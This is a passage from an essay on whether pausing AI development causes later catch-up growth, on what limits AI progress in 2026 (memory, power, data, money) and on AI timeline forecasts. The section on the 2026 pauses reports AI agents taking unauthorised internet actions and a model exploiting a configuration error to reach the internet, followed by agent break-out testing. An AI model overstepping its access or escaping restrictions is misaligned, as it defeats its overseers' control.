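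Heninger also cites a study by Zach Freitas-Groff of policies that American states decided by close referendums. The chance that such a policy was still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and then levelled off. This supports Heninger only in part, because it suggests that rules last a long time but also that most closely contested ones eventually end.

Stein-Perlman lists several ways a cap on training runs could end abruptly. The law might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might panic about a foreign rival's progress. Companies could also move abroad or hide their training runs, and hiding them gets easier as chips spread. He recommends that governments plan what comes after a cap, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits. If a cap rose tenfold a year from $10^{26}$ FLOP, it would reach $10^{28}$ in two years, whereas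 removing it would allow that hundredfold increase at once.

Supporters of international limits often object that the sudden-jump argument doesn't apply to their plan. One agreed that a temporary pause followed by no limits would make a fast jump more likely, but said nobody was proposing that. They want a pause to last until permanent rules are ready. There is a separate dispute about whether those rules would arrive in time.

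### Whether the inputs would keep growing

Heninger's other reasons concern the money and people lost during a pause. Investors fund a new technology because they expect it to be important, and a ban, even a temporary one, gives them a reason to invest elsewhere. Students choose other careers, and experienced researchers leave. Funding could recover quickly after the ban, but the supply of researchers would take longer.

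AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a pause might slow progress in chips too. Jet engines were different because aircraft makers, not racing drivers, bought nearly all of them. Stein-Perlman adds that AI progress leads to further progress in other ways. Better models bring in revenue, attract staff, generate useful data and help with research, and a paused company would have less of all of these.

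*against argument from overhang risk* applies the same reasoning to algorithms and to the tools and teams that large training runs need. Some of this work has to be done in order, so much of it might take as long after a pause as without one. The post cites the 2023 chip shortage as evidence, because manufacturers who were slow to expand during a boom would presumably be even slower after losing their biggest customers.

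The commenter who calculated the 32,000-fold jump replied that Nvidia also sells chips for video games, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising. Games are now a small part of Nvidia's business, but running models is a very large part, so the second point still holds. Another reader thought the answer depended on the kind of pause. If governments stopped all AI research, only hardware would improve much. If they stopped only the largest training runs, which this reader considered more realistic, about 90% of the overhang problem would remain.

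This second kind of pause is the most likely to lead to fast growth afterwards, and a ban on building advanced chip factories would be the least likely. One commenter preferred such a ban because nobody can quickly make up for a factory that opens five years late.

### How bad late but rapid progress would be

A pause can leave more time before AI becomes dangerous even if growth is faster afterwards. Suppose AI's capability rises from 0 by 1 point a year and becomes dangerous at 5. A pause holds it at 1 from the end of year 1 to the end of year 4. Suppose also that safety researchers learn most from models with a capability between 3 and 5.

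| After the pause | Becomes dangerous | Time between 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No pause took place | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Growth resumes at the old rate | Year 8 | 2 years |
| Growth resumes at twice the old rate | Year 6 | 1 year |
| AI is back on trend within a year | Year 5 | 6 months |

If AI returned to its trend within a year, the pause would not delay dangerous AI, and researchers would lose 18 months with the most useful models. If growth only doubled, the pause would delay dangerous AI by a year but halve the time researchers have with those models. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much more researchers learn from advanced models than from the ones they already have. Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable shortly before dangerous AI arrives, when models are more powerful and people have a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like.

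*against argument from overhang risk* points out that people who make the overhang argument usually expect the final stretch to be short even without a pause, perhaps a couple of years. The jump after a pause would therefore have to happen within months, or a year at most, to leave them much worse off. The post argues that companies probably couldn't use so much new compute well so quickly.

Stein-Perlman also distinguishes stopping training from stopping deployment. A company that keeps training new models but doesn't release them can still share them with safety researchers. The public would have less chance to adjust, because people mostly get used to AI by using it.

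### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning after AI agents in tests took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Each company then announced a second halt in the autumn. The companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, give the lengths of the two summer halts.

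| Company | Announced | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | August | Reinforcement learning on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

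OpenAI's September halt began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found, so some of its AI systems were working during the pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. The company tightened limits on internet access when it resumed, which fits Heninger's view that bans rarely end without leaving some restrictions behind.

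Anthropic's later delay was part of a campaign by its chief executive, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve its security and the alignment of its models, meaning how well they act on human values and intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

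Anthropic's other work continued, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company released two new models on 9 November. It also notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or could check when pretraining starts. But Anthropic had already told investors, in an October document, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Because a false statement there would have carried legal risks, *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the company probably did postpone something.

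A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause might slow its progress very little.

Investors did not seem to lose interest, though Heninger thinks they would after a ban. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. But a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy shares, so we can't tell how investors judged the delay. They also had no reason to react to a six-week delay as they would to a five-year ban.

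As of early December 2026, neither company seems to have published a comparison of its progress before and after a pause, and Anthropic's second pause was not yet over. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. METR was not testing the effect of the pauses, but a speedup like this would make that effect hard to measure. If the pace of progress doubles every year, it rises by about 8% in six weeks even without a pause, and an observer could easily mistake that rise for catch-up growth.

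The pauses were also too short to have a visible effect. At 15 points a year, the Epoch index rises by less than half a point in 11 days and by 1.7 points in six weeks. Two successive versions of Claude Opus have differed by one point, and companies don't release models on a regular schedule. Little extra compute could build up either. If a company's compute grows 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's did for a time after 2022, it grows by about 4% in 11 days and 16% in six weeks, compared with almost 700-fold in five years.

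A halt at a single company also leaves much of the argument untested, because its competitors keep training, so it can copy what they learn, and investors and chip makers have little reason to change their plans. The company can use its chips for other work during the halt. Even if it published monthly measurements of its models and a record of how it had used its chips, the data would mostly show how well one laboratory reorganises its work.

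## What limits AI development in 2026

The safety pauses of 2026 delayed OpenAI and Anthropic by only weeks, so most of what limits AI development must be something else. When an input is the binding constraint, its price usually rises, buyers queue for it, and other inputs sit unused. Getting more of it then raises output quickly.

These signs can be misleading. Prices rise for many reasons, and buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need. The effect of getting more of a resource is the closest sign to what "binding" means, but it is hard to observe because nobody can add a power station just to test its effect.

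### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024) estimated how large a training run each of four limits would allow one company to carry out by 2030. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest run in 2030 would take about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Supply behind the estimate |
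|---|---|---|
| Power | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ | 2–45 gigawatts for one company, spread over many American sites |
| Chips | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of the time |
| Data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens of text, images, audio and video |
| Network delay | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ | The shortest time in which chips can finish each update to the model |

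The power estimate started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or about 6 gigawatts.

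Network delay matters because a model learns in a sequence of updates, and each must finish before the next begins. More chips can process more text per update, but beyond some point the extra text barely improves the update.

Epoch AI thought power would probably limit AI development first, and chips second, but its estimated ranges overlap so much that this order is only a guess. It also noted that packaging and memory were what held back chip production in 2024, and it expected manufacturers to expand both.

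### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed data to the logic. Packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the logic for most AI chips, could package about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 and planned to more than double that by the end of 2024. Even so, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of its packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

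TSMC kept expanding through 2025, and the four companies' share of its packaging fell to 80–85%. But by the second half of the year, they were taking nearly all of the world's HBM. More packaging meant more chips, and each new chip needed more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for its older H200. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

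The four companies' share of HBM exaggerates how much scarcer memory has become. American export controls shut out Chinese buyers at the end of 2024, which would have raised that share anyway. Sold-out factories and rising prices are better evidence of scarcity.

Advanced logic was also in heavy demand, but the four companies used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers and could get more by outbidding phone makers. There is now less memory to win from other buyers, because data centres will use about 70% of the world's output in 2026, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious limit in the next few years, as AI chips take up more of TSMC's newest production lines.

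### The case for memory

The price of DRAM, the ordinary memory chips from which HBM is made, has risen sharply. HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* reports that the research firm TrendForce put the rise in contract prices at 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce put the next two quarterly rises at about 80% and 40%, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Its November forecast for the fourth quarter was 10–15%, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, these rises make DRAM more than five times as expensive as a year earlier.

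The slowdown doesn't show that the shortage is over, because many buyers have long-term contracts with price caps, and makers of phones and laptops can't pay much more. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments, and Han's industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for the next two or three quarters. But TrendForce expects total DRAM output to grow substantially from 2026 to 2028, according to *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Manufacturers may be withholding memory from some buyers to supply others. People in the industry also have an interest in making memory sound scarce.

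Memory is also in short supply. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), has sold everything it will produce in 2026. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and the machines inside them. These offers are stronger evidence of demand than large orders, because customers can cancel an order but can't easily recover money spent on a production line.

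Installed chips can also stand partly idle because memory is too slow. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anybody can download. Suppose the rack serves $B$ users at once, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. At the chips' advertised speeds, the time needed in milliseconds is roughly

$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B).$$

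The left-hand term is the time spent on arithmetic, and the right-hand term is the time spent moving data in and out of memory. With 100 users, arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving data takes 919, so the arithmetic units work only about 16% of the time. The two times are equal at 869 users, and above that number arithmetic is the limit. The right mix of users can therefore keep the chip's arithmetic units and memory both busy, as long as the users' conversations fit in that memory.

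Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw AI compute grew 2.6-fold. The larger, faster memory in newer chips probably explains some of the difference, and better software may also contribute.

Nvidia's unconfirmed plans for its Rubin Ultra chip may be the best evidence that memory is limiting production. The company is reportedly considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply would be enough for 50% more chips. Stacks with fewer layers cost 10–20% more per unit of memory, so Nvidia would have little reason to consider them if it could buy more memory.

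The memory shortage could absorb a growing share of large cloud companies' capital spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicts that this spending will grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, while memory's share rises from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If the companies spend 100 units in 2026, 47 would go on memory and 53 on everything else. In 2027 they would spend 150 units, 102 of them on memory and 48 on everything else. On TrendForce's price figures, DRAM would cost nearly 60% more on average in 2027 than in 2026, so higher prices would account for more than half of the extra spending on memory.

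The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has still risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Limited memory supply keeps that growth below what buyers would pay for. Supply will be slow to catch up because a new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start working. Manufacturers are also wary of building too many plants. In 2023, when memory prices collapsed, SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, or about $6 billion.

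### Whether power is the real limit

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Some direct evidence supports this. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was no longer a shortage of chips, and that he might have chips in storage because he lacked buildings with the power to run them. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Transformers, which used to arrive in 24 to 30 months, now take four or five years. The utility AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centres because its grid could not supply them.

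The price of power has also risen sharply. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, pays power stations to be available when demand is high. According to Orrerie's unsigned report *The Power Bill*, the price PJM pays rose from $28.92 to $329.17 per megawatt per day in two years. That is about $120,000 a year for each megawatt, while the chips that use a megawatt cost about $17 million by Epoch AI's 2024 figures. The increase therefore costs an AI company less than 1% of the cost of its chips a year, so it will hardly discourage anybody from building.

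Epoch AI makes a broader version of this argument. If AI companies had to pay for every power station they needed, including carbon capture equipment, their hardware would cost about 20% more. By 2030, the increase would be about 40%, because a dollar should buy more computing power. Companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars can afford that, and they can build gas and solar plants in under two years. By December 2025, Epoch AI's researchers thought power was less of a bottleneck than most people believed, according to *AI energy use*.

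This shows that AI companies can afford power, but not that they can get it in time. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* says the United States has enough energy but takes too long to connect new users and power stations to the grid. The median wait to connect a power station rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. The queue is first come, first served, so paying more doesn't necessarily move a company up it. A company can generate power on site instead, but manufacturers of large gas turbines have sold most of their output until about 2030.

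The existing grid also has some spare capacity, because it has to meet peaks in demand that last only a few hours. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* reports an estimate by Duke University researchers that the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if the new users cut their demand for 0.25% of the year, or about 22 hours. By comparison, all the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The estimate depends on the new users being in the right places, and some of them would need batteries or generators to keep working during the cuts. A 2025 Texas law moves towards this approach by requiring large new users to accept being cut off in an emergency.

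Long queues for grid connections are poor evidence of how much power AI companies need. British applications rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, largely because of data centres. Developers apply early and repeatedly because they may lose their chance if they wait. When AEP Ohio began to charge data centres for most of the capacity they reserved, whether or not they used it, requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

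The 2024 study appears to have been too cautious about power. It projected about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States by 2030, and the world reached about that much in 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because some of that capacity is outside the United States. Still, power companies' plans were a poor guide to what AI companies would build.

Memory prices rose more than fivefold, whereas they would have fallen, and chips would have piled up, if power were the main limit everywhere. Power probably decides where companies can build and delays many individual projects, while memory limits the total number of chips they can install. Power may become more important. TrendForce's main forecast is that DRAM prices will fall from early 2028, partly because limits on electricity may slow the building of data centres and so ease the memory shortage.

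### Data after reinforcement learning

In 2024, the largest known training datasets had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the public web had about 500 trillion. Training a model thirty times as large on thirty times as much data takes 900 times as much compute. If training compute grew fourfold a year, developers would run out of web text in about five years, around 2029. By that estimate, they would still have web text left in 2026, so the fact that they do doesn't by itself show that newer methods removed the limit.

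Those methods do make web text less important. Reinforcement learning requires problems and a way to check the answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised a model's score on a school mathematics competition from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek trained the model using automatic checks of its answers instead of solutions written by people.

But it had already learned from a huge amount of human text. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that models without reinforcement learning solve at least as many problems as models with it, if both are allowed enough attempts at each problem. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, developers still need better pretraining, which requires more data. Longer and more varied reinforcement learning might add new abilities,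 and the methods of 2026 use far more of it than the ones the Tsinghua group tested.

Synthetic data, data that a model generates, can also extend the supply of text. In 2025, Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, tested this by training one model ten times on the same encyclopedia text and another once on each of ten rewritten versions. The first model answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, and the second about 29%. Rewriting a text helps a model learn the facts in it, but doesn't add new ones.

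Developers now seem to lack good practice tasks more than text. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces and other environments for reinforcement learning. Judging whether a business plan was wise is much harder than checking whether a program runs, and may take years. Data may therefore limit particular abilities even though it doesn't limit AI as a whole. Companies are still competing for every chip they can get, which would be unlikely if they had run out of useful things to train on.

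### How much companies can spend

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year in May 2026. Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. With spending growing this fast, the leading companies are unlikely to be short of money.

Smaller companies are finding it harder to borrow. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, plans capital spending of $37–39 billion in 2026. It paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, and its shares have lost a third of their value this year, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. Its chief executive says there is a limit to the cost it will accept to expand. Net debt at IREN, a similar company, has grown from $216 million to $4.4 billion, and its shares fell by 42%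 in a month.

Some of the money comes from the companies that sell the chips. Young companies that Nvidia has backed may account for about a quarter of its revenue next year. TrendForce warns that if Nvidia lends less to firms like these, they may buy fewer servers and less memory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also warned that several chipmakers may be planning around the same orders from the same few customers. If so, current demand is lower than it appears.

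AI companies eventually need enough revenue to justify their spending. If AI hardware lasts five years, $1 trillion of it costs $200 billion a year to replace, not counting electricity or staff. Larger projects also take longer to build, so companies have to commit money earlier. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that Meta's much larger Hyperion will take four or five years. Investors in such a project have to guess how much revenue AI will generate around 2030.

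Without more total spending, the leading developers can keep growing only by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of it in 2025. If their compute grew 3.5-fold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to all of it in about four years. Other companies need compute too, so long before then the world would have to add compute faster than it does now, and money could become the binding constraint for the largest companies as well.

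### What limits the use of AI

The inputs that limit AI's capabilities may not be the ones that limit its economic effects. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In autumn 2023, about 4% said they had used it to produce goods or services, and two years later about 10% did. At the end of 2025, about 18% answered yes to a new question about using AI in any business function, and around a fifth have done so in 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, AI models went from writing short pieces of code to completing software projects that take a person many hours.

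The Census figures count a shop with five employees the same as a bank with 50,000, so they understate how many people work with AI. They also don't show how much each firm uses AI. At Meta, 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million per employee. Most firms that answer yes to the Census question presumably use far less.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the economic effects of AI will take decades to appear, however quickly the models improve. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and adopting those products. People and organisations have to change their habits, rules and ways of working before a product is much use to them, and this takes longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

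Their main precedent is electricity in factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners only replaced the engine with an electric motor, which gained them little. The large gains came nearly forty years after the first central power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

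Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use electricity, but a good enough AI system might fit into a firm as a new employee does, by reading its documents and asking questions. Patel pointed out that today's models are poor at learning a job this way. If they improved, firms could adopt AI much faster, and better capability would have removed part of the limit on use. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that firms also need time to decide what they can trust such a system to do and who is responsible for its mistakes.

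Slow adoption can't be the only limit on use, because demand from existing users is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens people want at current prices is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. Its estimates of the actual levels of supply and demand are much rougher. At the end of 2025, the Nvidia chips it counted could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of users' requests, while demand was between 200 million and 4 billion. A shortage could have begun already or still be a year or more away.

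A software company that runs AI agents all day may be waiting for chips, while an accounting firm hardly uses the model it has access to. Doubling the supply of memory would help the software company almost at once, but the accounting firm would only get a lower price for a model it could already afford.

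## What each view implies for AI forecasts

AI companies may be shorter of memory chips than of anything else in 2026, but a forecaster still has to decide whether more chips would bring powerful AI much sooner. People who hold the last-step, resource and several-inputs views disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, how abrupt the change will be, and how much warning the trend gives.

### A worked forecast

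Suppose an AI that could do all of a company's research needs 2,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the company has enough after

$$\frac{\ln 2000}{\ln 12} \approx 3.1 \text{ years.}$$

On the resource view, the AI arrives at about that time or soon afterwards.

Now suppose the AI also needs an idea that nobody has had, and that researchers have a 10% chance of finding it each year. The chance that they are still looking after $t$ years is $0.9^t$, which falls to half after about 6.6 years. By then physical compute has grown about 130-fold over another 3.5 years. The missing idea therefore delays the AI and makes its arrival more abrupt, because the company could run about 130 times as many copies at once as it could have in year 3.

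The spread around the median is wide. There is a 28% chance that somebody finds the idea before the compute is ready, in which case the search causes no delay, and a 25% chance that the search takes more than 13 years.

On the several-inputs view, extra compute can partly make up for the missing idea. Suppose a hundred times as much effective compute would let the company do without the idea. That would take another 1.9 years of growth, so the AI would arrive within 4.9 years even if the company never found the idea.

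| Assumption | Median arrival | Spare physical compute at that date | Warning from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea is missing | 3.1 years | None | Gives the date |
| An idea is missing and nothing can replace it | 6.6 years | 130-fold | Gives only the earliest date |
| An idea is missing, but 100 times the effective compute can replace it | 4.9 years | None, though finding the idea later would cut costs a hundredfold | Gives the earliest and latest dates |

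Someone who holds the resource view would object to the fixed 10% annual chance. If more compute lets researchers try more things, their chance of success should rise. With a 10% chance in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% in the third, they have a 57% chance of finding the idea within three years, and the median date goes back to about 3.1 years.

The 130-fold surplus also depends on compute growing fourfold a year for 6.6 years. If hardware per dollar doubles every two years, spending has to grow 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that growth rate, it would be spending nearly $1 trillion a year after 3.1 years, when compute became sufficient, and about $37 trillion a year, almost a third of today's world economy, by the median date. Investors won't pay that much. If spending stopped growing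 after 3.1 years and only hardware improved, the surplus would be about 3.4-fold. The missing idea would delay the AI just as long, but the AI would arrive much less abruptly.

Warning is harder to get if an idea is missing. Because the chance of finding it stays constant in this example, a forecaster who has waited six years should still expect a median wait of another 6.6 years. In practice nobody knows the chance, so a long search without success is a reason to lower one's estimate of it.

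If no idea is missing, partly capable systems should appear some time before AGI. Tom Davidson's best guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, closing that gap would take 3.7 years. If a missing idea blocked most tasks at once, the world might not get those years of partial automation.

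These cases also show why a single median date is a poor summary of a forecast. A forecaster who gives even odds on whether an irreplaceable idea is missing should put 64% on the AI arriving in about three years, but 10% on it taking more than 15.

### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is six years old, so people can check some of its inputs. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford that much. By transformative, she meant that the AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned when she released the report that its numbers were still in flux.

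Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would require, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, called anchors. Some started from the computation a human brain does. The largest was all the computation done by all animal brains over the history of evolution, about $10^{45}$ operations. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander.

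Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks its structure held up well but that 2052 now looks about twenty years too late. Using a comparison by John Crox, he reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. She was fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year and they improved threefold.

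That error matters because it compounds. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, and Alexander estimates that the target is about twelve orders of magnitude higher. Closing that gap takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Growth of about 2.4-fold would reproduce Cotra's median of 2052, so either she expected growth to slow later or Alexander's figure for her forecast is too high. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only two or three years, so the rate of algorithmic progress mattered far more than the worms that people made fun of.

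Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Alexander points out that matching AlexNet had become an easy task by then, and that later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

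Cotra then assumed slower progress than the study had found, because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on a transformative AI that nobody had yet built. She also thought such an AI might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. This reasoning is close to that behind the last-step view, and it made her forecast worse. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the error in the algorithmic rate, and the choice of study accounts for the rest.

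Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued more generally that Cotra should have allowed for a range of rates of progress in algorithms and hardware prices instead of treating them as fixed numbers. Under her model, AI had less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot how much hardware is available, but the amount needed is almost entirely unknown. His example was Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that supercomputers would perform ten trillion operations a second by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Supercomputers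 reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against the past. It seemed to imply that methods from before the Transformer could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute. He found this absurd, and the later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him. Extrapolated to GPT-2's size, their results suggest that an older type of network would have needed well over a hundred times GPT-2's compute.

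Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a cheaper route to AGI if the known one would take until 2050. The 2050 forecast would also be wrong if AI came much sooner by the known route. Alexander thinks this argument for earlier dates was basically right, although the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind has not appeared. A critic of Alexander's review replied that reasoning models were such a paradigm, since they brought large gains without the hundredfold increases in training compute that had separated earlier versions of GPT. Alexander considers them too small a change to explain an error of decades in the forecast.

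Cotra's error supports the several-inputs view. The 10.7-fold yearly growth combined a 3-fold gain from algorithms with a 3.6-fold gain from physical compute, so algorithms contributed nearly half on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who tracked only chips would have missed that contribution. The error is weaker evidence against the last-step view, because progress was faster than Cotra expected and did not depend on one identifiable idea. People who hold the resource view can reply that compute drove much of the progress in algorithms, and we can't tell from this record whether it did.

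When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's, the model gave a date of 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method works, because many forecasters now expect a similar date, though they could be wrong too. A commenter suspected that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date plausible. Alexander doubts this because Cotra had hardly any other research on the subject to use.

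### Predictions about missing abilities

People who hold the last-step view have made forecasts of a different kind, by naming something AI could not do without a new idea.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model would learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought even a "GPT-5000" would miss this because it was too obvious for anybody to have written down. By early 2023, OpenAI's models were answering questions about it correctly. LeCun's broader claim, that AI needs a better model of the physical world, is harder to judge, because answering questions about objects correctly doesn't show that a machine could physically handle them.

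In June 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, helped launch a prize for solving them and said that larger language models would not be enough without new ideas. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of the test. Chollet was largely right that larger models were not enough, but developers found what was missing within months. A forecaster who correctly identified the missing ability could still have been wrong by decades about when it would arrive.

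In 2016 Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that machines needed new ingredients to learn from few examples as people do, and that claim still stands. They pointed to a DeepMind program that had practised each Atari game for about 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the human player it was compared with. Better methods have since solved that version of the problem. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the median human score across a set of Atari games after two hours of practice on each. But language models still train on trillions of words, roughly 100,000 times as many as a child has heard by age 13.

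These models became useful anyway because developers could supply the extra text. An ability can therefore be missing without limiting progress if there is enough of something else to make up for it, as one would expect on the several-inputs view. This may not hold where examples are rare.

Three cases can't show how often such predictions succeed. People also remember confident mistakes better than cautious claims that held up. If a new method works, supporters of a prediction can call it the missing idea, and critics can call it another improvement to the old approach.

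People who doubt that language models are missing any abilities point out that the models keep passing tests that critics design for them to fail. Others reply that test designers prefer tasks with answers they can check quickly, and that these tasks are also the easiest to train on. They suggest enrolling a model in a remote university and seeing whether it graduates without help. This would test long-term learning better, but it would take years.

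### Whether an S-curve means a slowdown is near

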